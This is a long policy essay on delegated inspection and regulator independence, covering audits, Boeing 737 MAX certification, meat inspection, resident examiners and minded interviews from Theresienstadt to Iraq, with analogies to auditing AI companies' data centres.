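Suppose ten companies keep tidy books and cost $1 million each to audit, while ten others keep messy books and cost $1.5 million each. The auditors accept internal auditors' help at eight of the tidy companies and two of the messy ones, and the help saves nothing. The average fee is then $1.1 million with help and $1.4 million without it. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the help saves $300,000 per audit. She could adjust for each company's size, industry and past errors, but the auditor's private impression of the client is harder to measure.

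The bias could also hide a real saving, because large, complicated companies tend to have both big internal audit departments and expensive audits.

Audit quality is even harder to study. If companies whose internal auditors help with the external audit later correct their published accounts less often, the help may have improved the audits, the companies may have been better run from the start, or the audits may have missed more misstatements, which then went uncorrected. A lower fee is also ambiguous, because it may reflect more efficient work or less work. A trial that assigned help at random and then sent in a second auditor, much as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution readings in Gujarat, could separate these explanations.

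### Former auditors on the client's side

The rules on direct assistance cover internal auditors who formally take on audit tests, but much of the influence clients have on an audit comes from other employees. Many accountants leave audit firms for jobs in companies, where they become the main contact for the next team of auditors. In *When the client is a former auditor*, Daoust and Malsch interviewed 36 of these former auditors, who worked as chief accountants, controllers or financial analysts.

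These people know what auditors look for and prepare accordingly. One described sending the auditors an unusual transaction early, with his analysis and conclusion, so that any disagreement could be settled before it appeared in the file as an error. Another said that handing over files with the tests done and the supporting documents in order saved a lot in audit fees. Daoust and Malsch observe that such preparation also directs the auditors' attention and limits their questions. The client is betting that the auditors will not ask for anything beyond what their procedures require.

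During the audit, the former auditors often teach the people they deal with, who are mostly juniors, some of whom don't understand why they are running a particular test. One interviewee recalled steering two auditors, both former subordinates of his, away from lines of inquiry he considered a waste of time. Others argued against requests they thought pointless, or went over a junior's head to a manager.

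Some of this advice must have been good. A client who says a test will only repeat an earlier result may well be right, and the auditor couldn't have learned this as quickly alone. But Daoust and Malsch argue that auditors who learn their procedures from the client come to depend on it intellectually as well as for information. The client's influence on junior auditors is also hard for the audit firm to notice. If a junior never collects a document, the senior staff who review the file don't know it is missing.

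In some cases the auditors pressed the client's staff to do audit work. One interviewee said that the auditors wanted him to act as if he were the senior in charge of the audit, and that he had to refuse to do their analyses. He attributed this partly to being an alumnus of the firm. If he had agreed, a client's employee would have been doing audit work with no assessment of his objectivity and no written agreement. ISA 610 would not have allowed this as direct assistance, because he was an accountant in the client's business rather than an internal auditor.

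Thirty-six interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or how many errors they let through. The interviewees may also have exaggerated, as people tend to when describing their own cleverness. But they had little reason to make up that they managed the auditors, and a ban on direct assistance would not stop the practices they described. Daoust and Malsch want audit firms to develop internal methods for curbing this bias, starting with making their teams aware of it.

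### Supervision and the appearance of independence

People who would allow direct assistance rely on the auditor's supervision to guard against bias. The auditor chooses the tests, makes the judgements, rechecks some of the results and remains responsible for the opinion. If these controls prevent the helper's bias from affecting the audit, it shouldn't matter who pays the helper.

The argument is convincing for work such as sorting invoices by date, which the auditor could do herself if she had time. She can check any invoice to see whether the helper got it right. The argument is much weaker when she needs help because she doesn't understand the client's systems. She then has to ask the person she is supervising whether his answer makes sense, rather like the juniors in Daoust and Malsch's interviews. Outsiders would mostly want an AI developer's engineers for this second kind of work.

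The IIA, which represents internal auditors, offers another reason to trust them. It calls complete independence from management the defining characteristic of internal audit. The PCAOB's standard distinguishes this from the external auditor's independence, because internal auditors are not independent of the company. An internal auditor who reports to the board is fairly well placed to expose a sales department that inflates its figures, but has nobody higher to tell if the board itself would rather not know.

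Supporters of a ban can object that even if supervision often works, outsiders won't believe it does. The IAASB warns that excessive direct assistance may affect how people see the audit's independence, regardless of supervision. The American test is whether a reasonable investor "with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would think the auditor incapable of impartial judgement. An investor who knew that internal auditors had sorted some invoices and that the external auditor had rechecked a tenth of them would probably not be alarmed.

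But real investors know much less than this hypothetical one. ISA 610 requires the auditor to discuss her use of direct assistance with the company's board, but doesn't require her to tell shareholders. The auditor, who saves time by using this help, and the client therefore agree between themselves that the amount isn't excessive. A sentence in the published audit report listing the tests that internal auditors performed would partly meet this objection. A ban meets it more simply, since the reader doesn't have to judge how much help was too much.

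But a ban can deprive the auditor of useful information if it discourages her from talking to employees. Julian Thompson, the treasurer of McKesson and Robbins, uncovered the fraud there after he grew suspicious of the crude-drug business and discovered that credit reports on the sham sales agency were forged. An auditor can act on a warning like his without letting the employee perform any of her tests. The Chartered IIA wants to keep the ban and have internal and external auditors stay in regular contact.

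## What happened when regulators let company employees do the inspecting?

A financial auditor who borrows the client's staff still does the difficult tests herself and signs the opinion. Some regulators delegate much more. The American aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees decide whether parts of a new aircraft meet the safety rules, and the American meat inspection service has tried letting slaughterhouse workers judge which carcasses are fit to eat.

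### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of an American-made aircraft before it can be sold or used in the United States. It has relied on manufacturers' employees to help for more than fifty years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail how ODA worked at Boeing. The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee wrote the report after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

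Under ODA, the FAA gives its authority to a company, which appoints employees to a unit that acts on the FAA's behalf. A member of the unit might go through the tests and drawings for one system on a new aircraft and decide whether the design complies with the FAA's requirements. The FAA is then supposed to review the unit's work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issue the certificate if the design meets the minimum standards.

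Boeing had about 1,500 of these unit members, then called authorized representatives, while it was developing the MAX. They were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing supervised them and paid their salaries and benefits.

The older system also used company engineers, but the FAA appointed each one individually and gave each a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly because the agency wanted its experts to field fewer queries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check was gone. Engineers under the old system still faced pressure from their employer, but they also had reason to fear the regulator.

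The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff in 2019, of whom 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers. Boeing had more than 60 representatives for every FAA engineer. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. On the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

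### What the inquiries into the 737 MAX found

The MAX was an update of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

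Boeing had surveyed its representatives in 2016, when certification work on the MAX was at its height. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The respondents may not have been typical, but Boeing ran the survey and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Two senior managers on the MAX told committee staff that they knew of the survey and didn't see undue pressure as a significant issue.

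Pressure can also come from how a company divides the work. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an engineer who had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass, a clear case of the self-review threat.

The House staff documented four cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something important about the MAX and, as far as the staff could find, did not tell the FAA:

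- In 2013, Boeing employees feared that calling MCAS a new function would bring more certification and training work. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed.
- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew about the test.
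- In 2016, a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that the behaviour broke no requirement and made minor adjustments.
- In 2017, a representative knew that a warning light meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, later put the share at over 80%.

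Boeing disputes part of this account. Its lawyers told the committee that the 2013 meeting ended with a decision to keep the name MCAS. The committee's staff replied that the decision covered only the name employees used inside the company.

DeAngelo's distinction between the chance of detecting a breach and the chance of reporting it helps explain what went wrong. Boeing's representatives were good at detecting problems. In 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which is what happened in both crashes. The information reached Boeing's engineers but not the FAA. Often this broke no rule, because representatives had no general duty to pass their concerns to the FAA. The House staff concede that not all four cases violated FAA regulations or guidance.

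It is harder to say how much delegation contributed to the failure. Boeing would have run its own simulator tests under any system, and might have kept the results to itself. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to the House staff, FAA managers had also overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, and a government inspector can't do much about a problem if her manager sides with the company.

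Still, delegation removed an FAA review that might have caught the mistake. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated that review to Boeing. The panel thought FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. It also concluded that Boeing's internal procedures had stopped representatives from raising concerns freely with the FAA.

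### The 2020 act and the return of Boeing's authority

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each new unit member individually at companies that design aircraft, and to assign advisers whom the members can talk to directly. Manufacturers of large aircraft must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The act also makes it illegal for supervisors at these manufacturers to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, including by threats, harassment, or assigning other duties that conflict with the delegated ones.

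These changes respond closely to what went wrong on the MAX, but the company still employs the unit members. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

The act allows larger fines for undue pressure. Earlier fines could be very small for a company of Boeing's size. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases, both involving alleged pressure on, or interference with, unit members. The settlement was about 1% of the list price of one 737 MAX.

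The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. It took back this authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787, a larger model, in 2022. FAA officials tried to restore it in August 2023. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a blog post that generally favours delegation, the inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections.

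In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. Aviación al Día's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks* (2025) recounts that the head of the FAA admitted past oversight had been "too lenient." The inspector general urged the FAA to set measurable conditions that Boeing must meet before regaining delegated work. The Senate Commerce Committee noted that the FAA had agreed to do this by 30 September 2025, about six months after the agency was due to decide whether to continue Boeing's whole ODA. The FAA renewed the ODA in May 2025 for three years.

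From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the FAA announced that the two had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, and returned to Boeing the authority to certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July (FAA, 2026).

Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors was a good idea because both groups saw aircraft from the same production lines. A large gap between their findings would therefore have been hard to attribute to differences between the aircraft. But the announcement includes no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing their findings with its own.

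The comparison also tests for common defects much better than for rare ones. Suppose each side inspects 150 aircraft, and one aircraft in 200 has a grave defect. If the FAA's inspectors catch every such defect and Boeing's catch half, the expected counts are 0.75 and 0.375. The most likely result is that neither side finds any, so the two records look the same.

The comparison is also of little use for understanding the problem that caused the crashes. Boeing built the MCAS software as it had designed it, and an inspector checking finished aircraft against the approved design would have passed it. The failure was in approving the design, and the alternating weeks did not test how Boeing's unit handles design approvals. The FAA now describes that unit as an independent group within the company, but in 2021 the inspector general found that its structure did not ensure adequate independence.

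### Sorting carcasses before the inspector sees them

American law requires inspectors appointed by the Agriculture Department to examine livestock and poultry carcasses after slaughter. Traditionally, they stood at the slaughter line and checked each carcass for signs of disease by looking at it and feeling it. This catches tumours and abscesses but not bacteria such as *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which are invisible to the naked eye.

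In the 1990s, the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service began a trial in which plant employees inspected carcasses by sight and touch. Federal inspectors watched the employees and sometimes examined carcasses at random, according to Food Online's *Court Rules New Government Carcass Inspection Program Legal*. This gave the inspectors more time to test for bacteria. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Appeals court says USDA can't let company workers inspect meat* reports that consumer advocates supported the programme. The inspectors' union, the American Federation of Government Employees, opposed it and sued in 1998. The union had jobs to protect, but its argument about safety was also sincere.

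The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia initially sided with the department in 1999, according to its opinion in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman*. The judge thought that "inspection" didn't require a federal employee to physically examine each carcass, and that the programme was a rational policy choice.

The D.C. Circuit reversed this decision in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000). Government Executive's *USDA workers must do meat inspections, court rules* (2000) quotes the judges' summary of the department's position, that its employees could inspect "by watching others perform the task." The judges compared this to calling an umpire a pitcher because he watches other people throw. They held that the law requires federal inspectors to decide whether meat is fit to eat, and that inspectors in the trial program were examining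 people instead of carcasses.

The ruling was about the wording of two statutes, and a legislature could write a different law. The judges did not find that plant employees did the job badly, but they did identify a difference between knowing whether a worker seems to be following the procedure and knowing whether a carcass is diseased. An inspector who learns the first by watching the worker can still miss a diseased carcass that he missed.

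The department then redesigned the trial. Plant employees sorted the carcasses and removed the ones they thought unfit, and a federal inspector personally examined every carcass leaving the slaughter line. The union sued again, and lost in the D.C. Circuit because of this added inspection (*American Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Veneman*, 2002).

The redesign has an advantage that the court's reasoning did not depend on. An employee who takes a bad carcass off the line keeps it from being sold, and if he leaves it on, the inspector may see it, so he can't easily hide it from her and still sell it. By contrast, a company engineer can hide a problem from an auditor by swapping incriminating records out of the sample. The protection is weaker if the employee cuts away the sign of disease and leaves the rest of the carcass on the line.

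It also depends on the inspector having time to look. In 2014, the department opened a version of this system to poultry plants generally. One federal inspector can face a line moving at up to 140 birds a minute, which leaves about 0.43 seconds for each bird. This satisfies the rule that a government employee must look at every carcass, but she probably exercises little independent judgement. She relies heavily on the sorting company employees have already done.

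A 2019 rule extended the system to pigs. In plants that choose to take part, employees sort the live animals and the carcasses before federal inspectors see them. The rule cut the number of inspectors on a line from as many as seven to at most three. At the old top speed of 1,106 pigs an hour, this reduces the inspectors' combined time per pig from about 23 seconds to about ten. The rule also removed the speed limit, but in 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck that part down because the department had not considered worker safety.

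The department's inspector general examined the pilot scheme for pigs in 2013, about 15 years after it began, and found that the department had never properly assessed whether the scheme improved food safety. Only five of the country's 616 pig slaughter plants were in the pilot, but three of those five were among the ten plants with the most citations for breaking the rules. One had almost 50% more citations than any other plant in the country.

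These figures are worrying, but they don't prove that the pilot plants produced more dangerous meat. All five plants were large, and plants that slaughter more pigs tend to receive more citations. The pilot also freed inspectors from the line to look for violations elsewhere in the plant, so the same number of violations could have led to more citations.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, also reviewed the pilots in 2013. It found that the department had not evaluated the pig pilot and had used only limited data to evaluate the chicken one. GAO saw some benefit in letting inspectors spend more time on food safety tasks away from the line. But the department did not require specific training for the plant employees who took over the sorting. Federal inspectors were therefore relying on people whose competence nobody had established.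 ISA 610 requires auditors to check an internal auditor's competence before that person can help with an audit.

### The regulator's own staff on site

A regulator that wants to know a company well can also station its own people there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at American nuclear plants in 1978 and expanded the program after the accident at Three Mile Island the following year. These inspectors work full-time at one plant, and the government pays them.

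The NRC's rules require a plant to give these inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless she asks them to. These rules remove two of the problems with escorts, who can delay an inspector and reveal where she is.

Resident inspectors face the familiarity threat instead, since they may spend years working beside the same people. The NRC has therefore limited their postings, usually to seven years. It also bars them from owning shares in the companies that run nuclear plants.

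Resident inspectors can still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the plant. GAO later concluded that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given it inaccurate and incomplete information. In 2006 the operator admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million. The inspectors had free access to the plant, but the NRC still depended on the operator's staff to report what they had found on the reactor lid.

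The NRC's leadership also had a part in this. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency did so largely to reduce the cost to the company.

American bank regulators similarly keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks. They move the lead examiners to a different bank, usually about every five years. It can be a crime for an examiner to accept a loan or gift from a bank he examines, though the law exempts ordinary products such as credit cards and home mortgages. Since December 2005, a senior examiner who leaves the government has had to wait a year before working for a bank he recently oversaw. Congress passed this rule in 2004, after the lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job at the bank.

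Some insiders thought the examiners became too close to the banks anyway. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong. His interviewees said supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them. One said he saw capture set in within his first three weeks on the job. If he was right, moving examiners every five years is far too late to prevent it. But this is one person's impression, and Beim interviewed people who already knew that supervision had failed.

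There is better evidence that the choice of examiner affects the result. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied American banks that federal and state regulators take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal regulators lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state regulators did. Since the banks were the same, the difference most likely came from the examiners. Agarwal and colleagues attributed it mainly to state regulators' concern for the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks.

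Rotation and waiting periods, the usual remedies for capture, deal with friendships and job offers. But an examiner can also go easy on a bank because her agency wants the local economy to do well, and replacing her doesn't remove that incentive, because her replacement will work for the same agency. The same applies to the resident auditors some people propose for AI companies.

### When delegation was tolerable

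The best argument for delegation is that the regulator often cannot do the work itself. The FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers of all kinds, according to View from the Wing. The people who designed a system usually understand it better than an official who reads about it later. Duplicating their knowledge would mean paying for many more engineers, whom manufacturers also want to hire, and could delay new aircraft that are safer than the ones they replace.

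The safety record gives this argument some support. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data. But most aircraft flying in those years had designs the FAA approved before ODA existed, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve credit for the record. The House Transportation Committee's staff argue that the good years made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

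Delegation can fail even when company inspectors are honest. The MAX representatives who raised concerns inside Boeing seem to have done their jobs conscientiously. But they worked for people who had a schedule to meet, and once those people had explained a concern away, the FAA had no separate way of learning about it. The FAA's unions had warned in 2017 that later audits were unlikely to find a non-compliant design that company staff had passed. The unions weren't neutral, because they represented the engineers whose role the FAA wanted to reduce, but what happened with the MAX soon supported their warning.

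Delegated meat inspection has been more tolerable than delegated aircraft certification, although the evidence on its safety is thin. One reason is that government inspectors still look, if only briefly, at the carcass itself after employees have sorted it, whereas the FAA often saw only what Boeing's staff chose to send. The inspectors also have laboratory tests for bacteria, which measure the outcome without relying on anyone's judgement at the line. Their situation is close to that of Tirole's employer, who can control a supervisor if he can observe the true quality of the parts. Aviation has no equally quick measure, because a design flaw may not become apparent until an aircraft crashes.

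The slaughterhouse work was also more routine. Diseased livers look much alike, so an inspector can quickly tell whether an employee is sorting them well. MCAS was new, and judging whether it was safe meant questioning Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. The FAA's stated policy was to do this kind of work itself. The policy failed because the agency could hand over tasks one at a time as deadlines approached, and nothing stopped the delegated share from reaching 87%. A fixed list of tasks that the regulator may never delegate, like the one in ISA 610, would have been harder to weaken gradually.

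The FAA's experience with airworthiness certificates shows why a regulator should also keep the ability to do the work it delegates. When the FAA lost confidence in Boeing's inspections of finished aircraft, it sent its own inspectors and kept them there for years. It did not take back all the design approval work it had delegated to Boeing, and probably could not have, because its Boeing office had about two dozen engineers.

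## Can interviews be trusted when the host's representatives are in the room?

Boeing's representatives and the slaughterhouse sorters did part of the inspection themselves. An escort does none of it, but even a silent escort can change what employees say in interviews, which inspectors use to learn what isn't in the records.

Suppose an engineer in the imaginary data-centre inspection knows that his team labelled a training run as customer traffic. The inspector asks him what the team worked on in March, while the company's escort sits beside her.

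### How an escort affects testimony

The engineer's most obvious worry is reprisal. He could lose his job or bonus, and he gains little by speaking up. Sending the escort out of the room only partly solves this, because the company usually still knows whom the inspector met. If she interviews three engineers and then goes straight to the mislabelled run, he is one of three suspects. She can protect her sources by interviewing more people than she needs, perhaps thirty, and giving each of them about the same amount of time.

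The company may also have coached the engineer. Some preparation is harmless, since a witness who has looked up the dates gives better answers, but a company can rehearse a false story with him. The coaching happens before the interview, so it still works if the escort leaves. It works better if the escort stays, because he can check that the engineer keeps to the story and tell the next witness what the inspector asked.

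The company can also control who is available to interview. Suppose five of the site's 100 engineers know about the run. If the inspector picks ten engineers at random, she has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the company has sent all five on a training course that week, her chance is zero, however well she interviews. A list of approved interviewees, such as an AI company might give an outside evaluator, can have the same effect.

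Finally, the escort can signal to the engineer during the interview. He might frown, or answer a question before the engineer can. If he is the engineer's manager, his presence is enough to influence the answers. It also affects the inspector, who may avoid asking her best question because it would reveal what she suspects.

### What an escort legitimately protects

Companies have good reasons to escort visitors. A data centre contains dangerous electrical equipment, and its engineers know commercial secrets that have nothing to do with the audit. But an escort who is there for safety can walk the inspector to the interview room and wait outside.

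The company can't protect its secrets as easily when its escort is outside the room, because an engineer might accidentally describe an unreleased model. The company and the inspector can agree in advance which topics are off limits, and the inspector can sign a confidentiality agreement. If the company instead checks the inspector's notes for secrets afterwards, it learns what the engineer said almost as surely as if the escort had stayed.

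The witness has rights too, and may want someone there to stop the inspector from bullying or misquoting him. That should be someone he chooses who owes loyalty to him, such as a union representative or his own lawyer. The company's lawyer is a poor substitute because she represents the company. An engineer who asks for her may really want her there, or may be afraid that meeting the inspector alone would look disloyal, and the inspector can't tell which from the request.

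### Coached workers in factories

Factory managers have long had reasons to coach workers, because a brand may stop buying from a supplier that fails its labour audit. *BusinessWeek* reported in 2006 that a consultant had advised a Chinese pen factory to get workers with grievances off the site on the day of a Walmart audit. The factory had failed earlier audits but passed this one. In 2005, the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group, reported that managers in several countries told workers what to say to auditors. The group campaigns against weak auditing, so it had an interest in finding such cases, but it based its account on talking to workers away from their managers.

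Nobody knows how common coaching is, because successful coaching leaves no trace in the audit report. Workers may go along with it willingly because they could lose their jobs if the brand cancels its orders. Even a worker who hates the overtime may lie about it for that reason.

Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing the workers themselves and meeting them away from the factory. They can also use a survey method that grew out of a 1965 proposal by the statistician Stanley Warner. Each worker secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 60 of 100 workers answer "yes" when asked whether they have worked illegal overtime, about 50 of those answers come from the coin. The other ten come from the 50 or so workers who answered honestly, which suggests that about a fifth of the workforce has done it. This works even with a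 manager watching, because he can't tell whether a worker said "yes" because of the coin. But the method only estimates how common something is, so it would be little use for finding one hidden training run.

### Theresienstadt, 23 June 1944

Theresienstadt was a fortress town in occupied Czechoslovakia that the Nazis used as a ghetto and transit camp for Jews. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first asked to visit in September 1942. It already inspected prisoner-of-war camps, where it announced its visits and the authorities could tidy up beforehand. *What did he really see?*, by the ICRC's historian Palmieri (2026), explains that this made private interviews with prisoners especially important and that the ICRC normally treated them as non-negotiable, but it went to Theresienstadt without them.

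Between autumn 1943 and summer 1944, the Nazi authorities postponed the visit five times while improving the ghetto's appearance. In May 1944 they deported about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz, which made the town look less crowded. They checked the delegates' route several times beforehand, ordered prisoners to wear their best clothes, and banned disabled people from the street, according to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*.

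The ICRC sent Maurice Rossel, a doctor with about three months' practical experience as a delegate, and two Danish officials came too. Nazi officials accompanied Rossel throughout and let him speak to only one inhabitant, Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish administration, who gave a welcome speech. Rossel wrote his report in the standard format for prisoner-of-war camps, describing the housing, food and medical care he had seen, and indicated that conditions were acceptable. He also repeated the claim that Theresienstadt was a final destination, from which Jews were not normally sent elsewhere. The Nazis had by then deported tens of thousands of people from it, as a prisoner who felt safe could have told him.

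The French director Claude Lanzmann, who interviewed Rossel in 1979, thought the Nazis had fooled Rossel. Rossel still stood by his report, according to a summary of the interview in Oorlogsbronnen's *Maurice Rossel*. Palmieri believes Rossel saw through the show and hinted at it. Rossel repeatedly expressed astonishment and noted that the ghetto had food people couldn't find in Prague. He also photographed a concert where many in the audience were looking at him instead of the orchestra.

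The remark about food is fairly good evidence that Rossel was suspicious. The photograph is much weaker evidence, since people might stare at a foreign visitor for many reasons. In any case, hints were not enough, because anyone reading the report to find out whether the prisoners were in danger would have had to interpret its irony.

Rossel could instead have begun his report by saying that he had spoken to nobody in private and so could not judge how the prisoners lived. Financial auditors similarly decline to give an opinion when they can't get the evidence they need. The ICRC had reasons to accept the visit, including the risk that the Nazis would bar it from other camps if it refused, but it could have made the visit without delivering a verdict. That September it declined to publicise Rossel's impressions, partly because it feared that Germany would use them as propaganda, according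 to Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*.

### Private interviews in Iraq

United Nations inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 had much stronger rights than Rossel. Under Security Council Resolution 1441, they could interview anyone without Iraqi government observers and take witnesses and their families abroad. UNMOVIC, a commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear weapons.

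The resolution bound the Iraqi government, but a scientist could still refuse to meet the inspectors alone. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reports that UNMOVIC had at one point asked 13 people for private interviews and held none. One man came to the hotel with an official and insisted that the official stay as a witness. Iraq's chief liaison with the inspectors said his government had done its best to push the scientists to agree. The inspectors regarded their failure to get interviews as "a clear sign of noncooperation," according to a Daily Alert press summary.

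Blix offered another possible explanation to the Security Council on 27 January 2003. The scientists might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities didn't want them to say. A private interview was dangerous even for a scientist with nothing to reveal, because if the inspectors searched the right building the next day, he would be a suspect whether or not he had told them about it. An official in the room could clear him, and so could a tape recording, which several scientists later asked for.

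On 6 February, the first scientist agreed to a private interview. Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) reports that an adviser to Saddam Hussein announced the interview at a press conference while it was still going on, and that a source at the government's monitoring centre gave reporters the scientist's name. The government therefore knew who was being interviewed, even though the interview itself was private.

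By 18 February, UNMOVIC had interviewed only three scientists privately without a tape recorder, according to Reuters. On 7 March, Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for interviews and ten had accepted its terms (CNN, 2003), so seven of the ten had come forward in under three weeks. Blix found the interviews useful, but thought it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq and planned to request interviews abroad.

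TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* had reported a plan to interview scientists in Cyprus, but the inspections ended on 18 March, two days before the invasion, without any interviews abroad. Such interviews would have removed the minders but not every source of bias, because a scientist who wants asylum has a reason to say something that seems valuable. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to argue for war, and he admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

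After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found only a small number of old munitions. The inspectors had been right to suspect that minders inhibited the scientists, but the scientists weren't hiding the stockpiles that the American and British governments believed existed.

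Some officials had expected interviews to reveal what Iraq was hiding. A report of the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the war, records that John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, thought they could "uncover gaps in Iraq's cover story." But someone who already believes there is a cover story will hear a denial as part of it and a refusal as an attempt to protect it.

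Some invented numbers show how little either should have counted. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq has the weapons. A frightened scientist refuses a private interview 90% of the time if the weapons exist and 80% of the time if they don't. One refusal then raises the observer's estimate only to 53%. Thirteen refusals would raise it to 82% if each scientist had decided independently. But the scientists all lived under the same government and had the same reasons to be afraid, so the observer would learn most of what he could from the first few refusals.

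A denial in front of a minder is just as uninformative. If 99% of the scientists who knew about weapons would deny it with an official listening, and all those who did not know would truthfully deny it, one denial lowers the estimate from 50% to 49.7%. If a fifth of those who knew would admit it in private, a private denial lowers the estimate to 44%. That drop is modest, but several private denials from scientists the inspectors chose themselves could add up.

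An inspector who can't get a private interview should record that fact and mostly ignore what the witness said or refused to say. The obstruction can itself be a violation, as it would have been under Resolution 1441 if the Iraqi government had ordered the refusals. But it doesn't prove that a government is hiding weapons, because the government may be secretive about everything.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

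The PCAOB's inspections extend to foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but China resisted them for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), China issued rules limiting American access in 2009, and neither a 2013 memorandum nor a 2016 pilot inspection settled the dispute. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not fully inspect for three consecutive years. The law threatened more than 160 companies, according to *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Davis Polk.

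The PCAOB signed a protocol with China's finance ministry and its securities regulator, the CSRC, on 26 August 2022. The signatories didn't publish the text, and the two sides described it differently. The American account below comes from the SEC and from the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). The Chinese account comes from the CSRC's statement that December, in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022).

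| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to inspect | The PCAOB decides alone, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides make plans after thorough communication and coordination |
| Documents | Inspectors see complete files without redactions | Inspectors get the files through the Chinese regulator, which gives some personal data special treatment |
| Interviews | Investigators question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts | Interviews take place with the Chinese side's "participation and assistance" |

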